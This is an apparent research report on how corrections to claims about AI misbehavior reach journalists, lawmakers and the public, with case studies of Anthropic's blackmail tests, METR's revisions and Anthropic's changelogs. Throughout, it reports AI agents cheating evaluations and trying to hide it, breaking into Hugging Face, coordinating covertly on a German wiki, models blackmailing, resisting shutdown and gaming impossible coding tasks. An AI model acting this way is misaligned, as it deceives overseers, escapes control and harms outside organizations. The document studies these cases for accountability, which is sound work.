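OpenAI's own documents from the same day only partly fit this account. In its technical report, OpenAI described the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. In its shorter summary, it called looking up solutions a primary driver, but also said that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, because of their beliefs about the scorer. Both motives could have been present in different agents or at different times. Wijk and colleagues describe the agents' reasoning in much more detail, so their ranking of the motives deserves more weight, although it covers only the week of the attack.

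This change is hard to label as weakening or strengthening. The agents were still trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent planning to falsify its records to deceive people rather than the automated scorer. However, the new motive is worse for anyone who relies on such tests. Stealing an answer spoils one result, but a model that learns to make cheating look honest could undermine the tests that developers use to decide whether a system is safe.

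Forlini explained the new motive at length and pointed out that media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat. Her phrase "elaborate cover up" goes slightly too far, since the agents broke in to gather information that might help them hide their cheating. The correction did not reach everyone. A day later, OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the break-in to trials of a new mode for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, although both reports published the day before had traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test.

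### Who set the limits of the outside investigation

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who objected that OpenAI had set the terms of the outside investigation. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the arrangement to a plane crash inquiry that begins after the wreckage has been destroyed and allows only days to read the logs. Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". David Krueger of the University of Montreal argued that groups such as METR depend on AI companies for access, so they must consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it.

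Wijk and colleagues disclosed most of these limits themselves. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on July 7 to 13. The agreed scope left out the earlier incidents during training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's response, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them computing credits, and they used about $400,000 of these.

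OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out. For example, their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so they paraphrased others. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

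Apart from OpenAI's terms, the length of the transcripts also limited the investigation. They were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyze them, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators checked what they could but could not rule out that the model had misled them. They feared it might make the agents look more honest or better organized than they were. Extra time improved the work. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but the investigators received most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts only on their third, when they also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some project, was an agent's name.

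Errors in the AI analysis could make the published account either too alarming or not alarming enough. The restrictions on scope are more likely to have left out bad news. This makes it harder to compare the kinds of correction, because a company that controls access can influence which corrections appear.

### The German wiki

Nine days after the two reports came out, Reuters published a story about an earlier episode that neither had covered. In *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported that OpenAI agents had used DseWiki, a German programming site that anyone can edit, to exchange advice on cheating and avoiding detection. The activity began in May and involved more than 15,000 edits. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents created backups.

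Outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale, had found the edits in late August. Their evidence of OpenAI's involvement was circumstantial at first. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, and visitors from OpenAI had repeatedly come to the site after the episode. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters published its story.

The two sides disagree about the silence before that. Reuters' unnamed sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one, and argued that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and did not belong in a report about it. Willison said the alleged secrecy was the part of the story that made no sense to him. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received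 an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived, so OpenAI may have told a regulator before it told the public.

The wiki story strengthens the general claim that OpenAI's agents were escaping its control, without contradicting any detail of the July break-in. In August OpenAI had called the break-in an "outlier scenario" arising from a rare combination of events. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Reuters that the wiki episode suggested such behavior may not be confined to cybersecurity tests, where developers ask models to attack things.

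Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that the agents had reached 12 more websites, again according to outside researchers. According to the AI Incident Database, researchers at Parse published another reconstruction of the agents' activity during the attack on September 25, and OpenAI called it consistent with what it was already investigating. The follow-ups also introduced mistakes. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dated the episode to the spring of 2024, two years too early.

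### Whether the alarming corrections traveled further

There seems to be no public count of the articles about each change or of their readers, so the headlines are only a rough guide to how much attention each received. Alarming changes, such as OpenAI's admission and the wiki episode, got their own stories, while the reassuring ones mostly appeared as qualifications inside stories about something worse. If readers remember headlines better than qualifications, as the experiments by Ecker and colleagues suggest, they were more likely to remember the alarming changes even when an article reported both.

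But the changes differed in more than their direction. The corrections about Modal and the prototype concerned side issues and took a sentence or two to explain. The count of agents came from a long investigation into the central part of the story, and the wiki was a separate event that would have been news anyway. LaCroix and colleagues' relevance rule could also explain the pattern, since the news that Modal was not hacked matters only to people who thought it was.

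Most of the coverage described here also comes from a few outlets and from the OECD monitor, which has a built-in slant toward bad news. A single case like this can still count against sweeping claims. Journalists did not ignore the reassuring corrections, since Reuters published Modal's denial together with the news it qualified. Interest also lasted beyond the first week, unlike interest in most journal papers, because new and worse facts kept emerging.

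The two August reports offer a fairer test because they were published on the same day and contain both alarming and reassuring findings about the same event. For example, OpenAI reported that in its own early experiments, the safeguards it uses for customers could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that some agents had refused to join the attack. Forlini's article on the reports mentions the 700 attackers but neither of these findings. It also omits an alarming finding, the agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so this article alone can't show whether alarming findings get more coverage. Researchers could list every finding in both reports and ask raters who have not seen the coverage to judge how alarming, important and easy to understand each one is. They could then count how many outlets reported each finding and record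 whether it appeared in the headline or only in the text.

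## What the public and policymakers took from the claims

Members of Congress discussed both the blackmail test and the Hugging Face break-in soon after the first reports. Their hearings and letters show which version of each story they used, and whether they mentioned the test conditions or any later correction. The public's beliefs are harder to trace, because polls about AI seldom show which story a respondent has in mind.

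### The blackmail test in a House hearing

On June 25, 2025, days after Anthropic published its study of 16 models, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on competition with China over AI. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, testified. The hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), includes three descriptions of tests like those in the study.

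| Speaker | Version of the claim | Conditions given | Missing or confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid replacement | Fictional company, extreme experiment, not seen in the real world | How often it happened, and that the researchers had closed off other options |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi, Democrat | An AI named Alex let a human named Kyle die in order to save itself | An experiment | How the test worked and how often this happened |
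| Neal Dunn, Republican | Claude blackmailed its chief engineer and tried to avoid being turned off despite clear instructions | An experiment, which Dunn emphasized | Apparently combines two different tests |

All three said the behavior came from an experiment, so nobody told the committee that Claude had blackmailed a real person. But some details were wrong. The phrase about clear instructions fits Palisade's shutdown test, in which OpenAI's o3 sometimes disobeyed an order to let itself be switched off. The Claude models in that test never interfered when given that order. Dunn said he was quoting one of Clark's newsletters, and he wasn't sure at first whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude.

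Krishnamoorthi was asking about a different scenario from the same study. He said that Anthropic had "created an AI named Alex", but Alex was a role that the researchers gave to existing models, including ones already on sale. His wording suggested a system built for the experiment, which made the finding sound less alarming. When he asked whether Alex had chosen to kill the human, Clark answered that models sometimes take such actions in extreme scenarios. "So the answer is yes," Krishnamoorthi said, and Clark replied, "Correct." Quoting only those last two remarks would leave out the word "sometimes".

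None of the three could have mentioned a reanalysis, because Palisade's follow-up and Google DeepMind's critique did not come out until July. But Anthropic had already published a list of the study's limits, which Clark reduced to the phrase "an extreme experimental situation".

Dunn then asked whether he should worry that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data. Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, supported publishing the research but pointed out that this doesn't explain why Dunn shouldn't worry. The criticism is fair, because Dunn had asked whether bad behavior would happen and Clark answered whether people would find out about it. As with the plain correction in the warehouse fire experiments, Dunn learned that the event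 was only a test but got no other explanation for the model's behavior. Clark could have told him that the emails had left the model little choice except blackmail or replacement, but he could not have given Anthropic's fuller account of the cause, which appeared almost a year later.

Dunn also asked whether Chinese AI could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark said yes, although the research he then described showed that people can deliberately put such a "sleeper agent" into a model. In the official transcript, he says that a triggered model might start "writing in secure code", but he almost certainly said "insecure code", which means the opposite.

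### Results chosen to be described

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team made the remark about "visceral" results that Willison reposted. The team member told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The results were meant to make the risk of misalignment real to people who had never thought about it.

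This account of the purpose comes from one unnamed person, and wanting to persuade policymakers doesn't make the results false. But the remark is another reason not to treat the scenario as typical, because researchers who want a memorable result will choose a different test from those who want to know what usually happens.

The hearing shows why someone might want such a result. Members had five minutes each for questions, and most of the discussion was about chips, energy and China. An abstract warning that models may pursue unintended goals would have been easy to ignore, but members of both parties asked about the experiments. Clark used the blackmail example to argue that the government should be able to test models itself through the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Engagious test of messages about the Hugging Face break-in later provided similar evidence.

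Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, defended Anthropic for publishing the blackmail result but worried that headlines would make people wonder whether every chatbot was plotting against them. She also feared that the backlash would lead other companies to publish less. In response to another Anthropic test, in which Claude reported its users to the authorities, some social media users had said they no longer trusted the model or the company.

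If only the most open company gets alarming headlines, the others have a reason to stay quiet, and the public may conclude that the open company's models are the dangerous ones. Goldman noted that Google had published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one. These examples make her concern plausible because they show that companies were already willing to delay or withhold such documents, but both came before the reaction to Claude Opus 4, so they don't show that the reaction made companies less open.

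Researchers could also lose credibility. A lawmaker who supports a bill because Claude "wants to survive" may feel misled on learning that the instructions and the story explain much of the behavior. This risk is smaller when the proposed policy doesn't depend on the disputed part of the claim. Clark's argument for government testing holds up well, because a gap in safety training is as good a reason to test models as a survival drive would be. Dunn's fear for his bank details depends much more on why the model acted as it did and whether it would do the same outside the test.

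### Database entries that stay as they were

Policymakers can also find old claims in official databases. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries from May 2025 on these experiments. The entry on the shutdown tests mentions "controlled tests", and the entry on shutdown and blackmail mentions "research experiments". Both classify what happened as a hazard, the monitor's term for an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. A careful reader would therefore not mistake either entry for a report of a real attack.

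The monitor does not appear to have changed either entry in response to the later research. The shutdown entry had no visible amendment in August 2026, and the combined entry had none in December 2026, though the monitor could have edited them without a note. Neither entry mentions the DeepMind reanalysis or Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail.

The hazard label on the shutdown entry doesn't need correcting, since a model that disables a shutdown script because its instructions conflict could still cause harm. The wording of the label's explanation is less defensible, because it describes o3 as modifying "its own shutdown code" when the script would have switched off the computer that o3 was using, not the model. The entry also combines Palisade's tests with another researcher's report that o3 had found a security flaw in Linux, which shows skill rather than disobedience.

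By August 2026 the monitor also had an entry on real break-ins, the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). New events get new entries, and old ones remain searchable. An official who counts entries to estimate how fast AI misbehavior is increasing would have to separate tests from real events and check whether later research had changed how the test results should be interpreted.

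### How Congress followed the Hugging Face story

The break-in was a real event rather than a test, and the first legislative proposals came before most of the facts were public. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Reuters (2026) reported that House members had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six members from both parties also proposed compulsory security audits for developers of the most powerful models. The Reuters report described a single escaped agent, and the number of agents involved became public a month later. The sponsors may have been working on the bills before the incident, so the timing doesn't prove that the first account of the break-in prompted the bills.

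About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Senator Maria Cantwell told a hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that "one of its advanced models" had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had already said that more than one model was involved. In her next sentence, Cantwell moved on to AI that designs viruses and toxins, a subject unrelated to the break-in.

Some later statements were more up to date. On August 6, Representative Ted Lieu's office published *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) on his website. The article included facts that had emerged only in the last days of July, such as the four-day duration and the exposed login details. It also correctly said that the agents had targeted a customer of another AI company, which several news reports had missed. But it described OpenAI's four accounts as access to "at least four" services.

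In September, lawmakers used the corrections as evidence against OpenAI. In a letter dated September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites. Reuters had revealed the use of the German wiki five days earlier. Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood Research could see. He called their work an "independent audit", which suggests something more thorough than their six-day visit.

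Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in response to OpenAI's technical report, according to Axios. He called it "reckless" that the company had not done more once its researchers knew what the agents were doing. His letter also quoted a warning by three Anthropic researchers that AI could kill everyone within ten years, so it presented the specific findings alongside a much broader fear. In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar's office cited the METR and Redwood report by its full title and complained that OpenAI had still not released the logs. Correction notices for journal papers rarely appear in policy documents, so it is unusual for a congressional letter to cite an investigation of an earlier claim.

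Most of the updates these lawmakers adopted made the story worse. This is weak evidence of a bias toward alarm, because the lawmakers were writing to hold a company to account and the worst new facts were the most relevant to that purpose. A fairer comparison would need documents written without that purpose, such as briefings by congressional researchers.

### METR's testimony

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists Chris Painter, METR's president, as the first witness. On July 28, according to METR's *Updates*, METR had published an outline of how outsiders could investigate such incidents, and its investigation with Redwood had come out in August. Painter could therefore describe what investigators had found in the agents' messages and reasoning, while Cantwell had relied on a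 company announcement. Painter (2026) began *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* by saying that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what researchers have observed.

Painter's testimony put the revised account of the agents' motive on the official record. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Painter explained that the agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it. He described the attack on Hugging Face as "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. This would have been new and important information for a senator who knew only the early news reports.

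Even here the numbers varied. According to Liu, Painter said that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, while earlier accounts had put the number in the tens of thousands. The difference affects how common the behavior looks, because the 1,200 agents that used the message board would be 12% of 10,000 but only 4% of 30,000. Another witness, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, said that the swarm that attacked Hugging Face was "about a thousand strong" (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), while Painter put it at about 700. Kokotajlo was comparing the swarm with future ones hundreds of times larger, and 700 would have supported his argument equally well, but people can now cite either number from the same hearing.

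In an exchange that recalled the story of Facebook's chatbots, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, replied, "Minus 12 months." He then explained that researchers had studied one OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. His first answer is much easier to repeat than this narrower explanation. The explanation concerns a single model's reasoning and doesn't show that AI systems had invented a secret language to talk to one another.

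### Which facts matter to a law

The importance of a correction depends on what a proposed law would require someone to prove. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley planned a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* identifies it as the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley announced with Senator Chris Murphy. A court deciding whether a company had been reckless would want to know what its staff knew beforehand, so OpenAI's disclosure of the early warning signs would matter more than the exact number of agents.

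Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to consider strict liability for death, physical injury and damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Whether a model wanted to survive or had merely received conflicting instructions would therefore make little difference to the developer's liability. Ohm also pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

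Other proposals depend even less on why the agents acted. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that would have a federal agency write standards to help companies identify the agents on their networks and the people behind them. Hugging Face had that problem in July, when it could not tell whose model had attacked it.

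The senators still disagreed even with better information. Liu reports that Senator Joni Ernst argued against a pause because China would not pause, while Gallego doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents run free. Their disagreement was about China, so correcting the Hugging Face story could not have settled it.

Lawmakers receive some of their evidence in private. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported plans for a closed session on September 16 with three speakers, including Ajeya Cotra, who had helped write the METR and Redwood report. Outsiders can't check which version of events the senators heard there. At the September 30 hearing, Senator Andy Kim noted a different problem, that companies may never disclose many of the incidents.

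### Why polls can't measure the effect of a missing correction

At the June 2025 hearing, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said polls clearly showed that the American public was concerned about AI and wanted federal rules. He may well have been right, but it is hard to tell from general concern how much effect any particular claim had. Pollsters often ask whether people feel more excited or more concerned about AI, and someone could answer "more concerned" because of blackmail, unemployment, electricity prices or children using AI for homework.

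Asking about a specific incident helps only if the answers show which version of the story people believe. "Have you heard that an AI model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down?" would get a yes both from people who know it was a test and from people who think the engineer was real. A better survey would include a follow-up question on whether it happened at a real company, in a test that researchers set up, or neither, with "not sure" as an option. It would also include an invented incident, because some people say they have heard of things that never happened. To detect the continued influence effect, researchers should also ask people to predict what an AI system would do in a new situation.

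Repeating even a good survey every few months would not isolate the effect of uncorrected claims. Suppose support for strict AI laws rose from 60% in spring 2025 to 70% in fall 2026. The blackmail and shutdown stories spread during that period, but so did AI products and worries about jobs, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. Any of these could explain the rise. Comparing people who know about a correction with people who don't would not isolate the effect either, because people who follow AI news closely enough to see corrections probably differ from others in their politics, education and prior views of AI.

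The cleanest solution is to show the correction to people chosen at random. Researchers would recruit a large panel before the next widely reported claim and record the members' views. After the claim had spread, they would find out who had heard it, and if a well-supported correction appeared, they would show it to a random half of those people. The other half would see an unrelated article of similar length. Some of them would see the correction anyway, making the measured difference a little too small. A month later, the researchers would ask everyone about the incident, AI in general and specific laws.

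Here is how the result might look with invented numbers. Of 10,000 panel members, 4,000 have heard the claim. A month later, 62% of the 2,000 who did not receive the correction support a strict law, compared with 58% of the 2,000 who did. The missing correction has therefore raised support by about 4 percentage points among people who heard the claim. Since they make up 40% of the panel, the effect on the whole panel is about 1.6 points:

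0.4 × 4 = 1.6

With groups of this size, the margin of error on the 4-point difference would be about 3 points either way, so a small panel could not reliably detect it. The study would also need to cover several claims, including some that were strengthened by later corrections and some that were weakened.

There are too few legislators for the same design to give precise results, but a smaller version could be run with their offices. A research group could send a short, accurate update on a disputed claim to a random half of congressional offices, and to the rest some weeks later. Raters who did not know which offices had received it first would then score the members' letters and speeches for accuracy. Staff in different offices talk, so some of the second group would hear about the update early and the comparison would understate its effect.

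## How AI developers and evaluators correct their own reports

Lawmakers can use a correction only if somebody publishes it. A company or testing group decides whether to fix an error in claims on its own website and whom to tell. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic have both left public records of how they do this.

### METR's graph, statistical error and changed experiment

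METR made its quickest correction within a day. METR's *Research Update* (2025), dated August 12, described how Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed on 18 real programming tasks. The model's code passed the automatic tests in 38% of attempts, but when METR reviewed 15 submissions by hand, none was good enough to use unchanged. A bar chart showed a confidence interval of zero to zero for the manual review, but 15 failures out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20%.

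On August 13 METR replaced the chart with a diagram of how the attempts turned out and added a changelog at the bottom of the page. In the changelog, METR admits that the interval was wrong and links to the tweet that contained the old chart. METR said it made the change mainly to show more detail, and mentioned the error second.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which METR expects an AI agent to succeed a given share of the time, usually 50%. Task length is measured in hours of a human expert's work. The time horizon measures ability rather than misalignment, but METR prioritizes measuring models when the result will inform an assessment of the risks of autonomous AI. METR keeps its current estimates on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

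To calculate a time horizon, METR gives a model about 230 tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which it crosses 50%. Until March 3, 2026, the calculation included a penalty on steep curves (a form of regularization). METR explained in a note on March 20 that the penalty had made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, this moved the 50% crossing to longer tasks and so overstated their horizons. The fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

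The same fix generally raised the 80% horizon, which METR also reports. In METR's model the two are related by a simple formula, where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the faulty calculation gave a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a steepness of 0.8, the 80% horizon would be about 1.8 hours. If the corrected values were 9 hours and 1.0, the 80% horizon would rise to about 2.3 hours even though the 50% horizon fell. A headline writer could therefore truthfully say that METR had overestimated or underestimated recent models, depending on which horizon they used.

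The update log on METR's results page has one line about the correction: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." It gives neither the size nor the direction of the change. METR also announced the correction on X, and its *Progress Report* (2026) links to that post. But readers had to wait 17 days for the note with the full explanation.

The mistake was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already disclosed, since its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The regularization penalty got a correction notice because it was plainly wrong, but the March note also showed larger effects from matters of judgment. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. METR (2026) estimated that allowing for errors in the task lengths could reduce it by 25% to 40%, but warned readers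 not to rely much on that figure.

METR's third revision concerned a study that had found AI slowed programmers down. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when METR allowed them to use AI. METR began a second experiment that August and reported in February 2026 that it had not worked as planned. METR (2026) gave these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
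|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, later study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New recruits, later study | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. METR also considered the new data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it, and these were probably the tasks where AI helps most. METR therefore thought the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. It did not say the 2025 result was wrong. The tools had changed, so this revision is more like a result for a new model version than a failed replication.

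Readers simplified the update, as they had simplified other AI findings. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objected to posts that presented the update as new research showing an 18% productivity boost. METR itself began the summary of its progress report by saying that recent models seem to "cause material acceleration", and only then explained that the method had become unreliable. METR had good reasons to believe that developers were now faster, including interviews, but in February it had called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup.

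Some of the original audience also missed the update at first. In Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blogger who remembered the 2025 result being "all over the place" had only just found the update from "back in February". This is one person's experience, but it shows that a reader can miss even a prominent update from the same organization.

### Anthropic's changelogs

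Anthropic puts a changelog on the second page of several system cards. The most serious entry concerns an evaluation much like the invented one at the start of this report, in which an agent deletes tests it can't pass. Anthropic gave its models programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and measured how often they cheated, for example by writing code that just returned the expected answer. In one version, the instructions told the models not to do this and to report any problem with the task.

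Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 originally gave cheating rates of 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4. On September 2, 2025, Anthropic corrected them to 19% and 7%. The correction strengthened the claim of misalignment for Opus 4, whose rate nearly quadrupled and was now higher than Sonnet 4's.

In the September version, the table's numbers changed, but its caption still states that Opus 4 did best with these instructions and that they reduced its cheating more than ninefold. The corrected table implies a reduction of about 2.7 times for Opus 4 (from 51% to 19%) and 7.3 times for Sonnet 4 (from 51% to 7%). Readers who trusted the caption would still think Opus 4 was easier to steer away from cheating than Sonnet 4.

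Anthropic had published the correct figures four weeks earlier in a document about Claude Opus 4.1, so for those weeks two of its system cards gave different figures. Anthropic mentioned the earlier publication in the changelog but didn't explain how the error arose.

Smaller changes sometimes received fuller explanations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic explained that a better method of detecting cheating had flagged three more solutions, and that it had marked these wrong instead of rerunning the test. The changelog also records that Anthropic inserted the word "frontier" before "models" in its commitment to report on the risk of sabotage for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. This narrowed the commitment as printed, but Anthropic said it was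 restoring the original wording, and the Opus 4.5 card does include "frontier".

That earlier card had also needed a correction. Anthropic had stated that it trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 now explains that the training data also included the public test puzzles. The card's original chart had shown scores on those test puzzles, so Anthropic replaced them with scores from a separate set that it had not used for training. The card's changelog also lists the removal of a repeated "of". Listing every change is honest, but it makes the important ones easier to overlook.

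The labels can also be misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 labels as a "Correction" a change from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in the description of a test. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, complained that the same card calls a change to Anthropic's safety policy a "clarification", although the policy itself calls it a revision. Zvi argued that the change made it harder for a model to count as dangerous in biology or chemistry, which would mean that the word "clarification" hid a weakening of the policy.

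A changelog contains only the edits that a company chooses to list, so finding unlisted ones requires an independent copy. The tracking site ConductAtlas (2026) keeps dated copies of such documents and stores a digital fingerprint of each version, which would make it hard to alter a copy unnoticed. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) recorded 251 changed sentences on July 14, along with a new changelog. Most of the changes were to spacing, punctuation and page layout, and ConductAtlas reported no apparent change in the safety findings. But an unlisted change to one important number would be difficult to spot among so many harmless edits.

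Anthropic also corrects ordinary web posts. On November 13, 2025, it announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. This was misuse rather than misalignment, since people chose the targets and tricked the model into taking part. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) originally gave the attack speed as "thousands of requests per second". The next day, Anthropic corrected this in a note at the foot of the post to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which could be a thousand times slower.

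The error was in the shorter post, which was probably the version most people read. In the full report, Anthropic had described thousands of requests in total, at several per second. SecureWorld's *Anthropic*, a trade-press story that cites the full report, used the milder wording. The correction weakened a striking detail but not the main claim, because even a few requests per second is faster than a person can work.

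These changelogs all come from one developer, so they don't show how OpenAI or Google DeepMind handle errors in their own system cards. OpenAI did publish dated updates to its account of the Hugging Face break-in. In its post on the shutdown tests, the Google DeepMind team disputed another group's interpretation, so the post doesn't show how the company corrects itself.

### Preprints and forum posts

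arXiv, the server on which many AI researchers post preprints, keeps every version of a paper with its date. Anyone can compare two versions, but authors don't have to list what they changed. A link to the paper usually opens the latest version, so a reader who follows it from an old news story may find different numbers from those in the story and no explanation.

Forum authors choose their own ways to mark a change. TFD (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated an overall speedup of 6%. A line at the top reads "Fixed exponentiation of estimated parameters", with no date and no indication of which results changed. Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, has the word "(Updated)" in its title, so people who see only a link know the text has changed.

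According to that second reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones shorten the true horizon. METR found in its March note that other reasonable curves would make the 80% horizons of recent models up to twice as long. Part of the disagreement is about what an 80% horizon should mean, which METR could not settle by fixing an error. A forum helps here because readers can argue about such questions directly below the post, where later readers will find the objections.

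### A conference track for refutations

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have weaker correction procedures than journals. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Position* that the largest conferences have no editors who can remove a flawed paper after accepting it, no way to compel its authors to withdraw it, and generally no way to attach a correction. Critics are left with blog posts, social media or less prominent journals. One example in *Position* is a published critique that had only 2% as many citations as the well-known paper it criticized.

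One proposal is for conferences such as NeurIPS to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and aimed at the central claims of an influential paper. The researchers whose work is critiqued could respond, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper.

The proposal goes beyond replications to cover work whose results are reproducible but whose conclusions may not follow. Schaeffer and colleagues cite "model collapse", the prediction that AI models will quickly get worse as they train on text that earlier models wrote. Some alarming results depended on the assumption that each model would learn only from the previous model's output. When researchers mixed in real data, the decline shrank or disappeared. The dispute over the shutdown experiments is of the same kind. Some of the people behind the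 proposal also wrote the model-collapse critiques, so they have a professional interest in giving such work more prestige, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

One objection to a special track for critiques is that important ones already get into the main conference. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that reviewers are often indifferent to work that only criticizes, and that some have ties to the paper being criticized. Another objection is that the track could attract petty or hostile submissions, which they hope strict criteria would keep out. They also admit that a refutation can be wrong. Researchers once reported that a defense against attacks on image classifiers did not work, then found mistakes in their own experiments and revised their claims. The track would therefore need a way to correct its own papers.

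*Position* appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings, but the closest thing so far to the proposed track is narrower. NeurIPS announced in its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* that it would try out the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an existing venue for reproducibility studies, as an official track in December 2026, but it did not present this as a response to the proposal. The papers must focus on whether published results are reproducible or hold more generally, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must accept them first. They will not be part of the NeurIPS proceedings.

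The new track accepts successful replications as well as failed ones, so its results should be less one-sided than a collection of refutations. But it covers claims from leading conferences and journals since 2025. Someone who reran the blackmail test from a system card would probably have to submit the work elsewhere, because Anthropic published that result on its own website.

### Comparing the corrections on five tests

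A good correction has a date, explains what was wrong and is visible to anyone who opens the original. The organization also sends it through the channels that carried the original claim and keeps the old version or wording available.

| Correction | Dated | Explained | Visible on the original | Sent to the original channels | Archived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: graph | Yes | Partly | Yes, at the foot | Unclear | Yes, by a link to the old chart |
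| METR: time horizons | Yes | Yes, after 17 days | Yes, in one line | Yes, on its website and X | Yes, in a comparison of old and new estimates |
| METR: productivity | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, on its website and X | Yes, with both sets of data |
| Anthropic: Opus 4 cheating rate | Yes | Partly | Yes, but with the old caption | Unclear | Old figures only |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, in a blog post | Yes, at a separate address |
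| Anthropic: attack speed | Yes | Partly | Yes, at the foot | Unclear | Old wording only |
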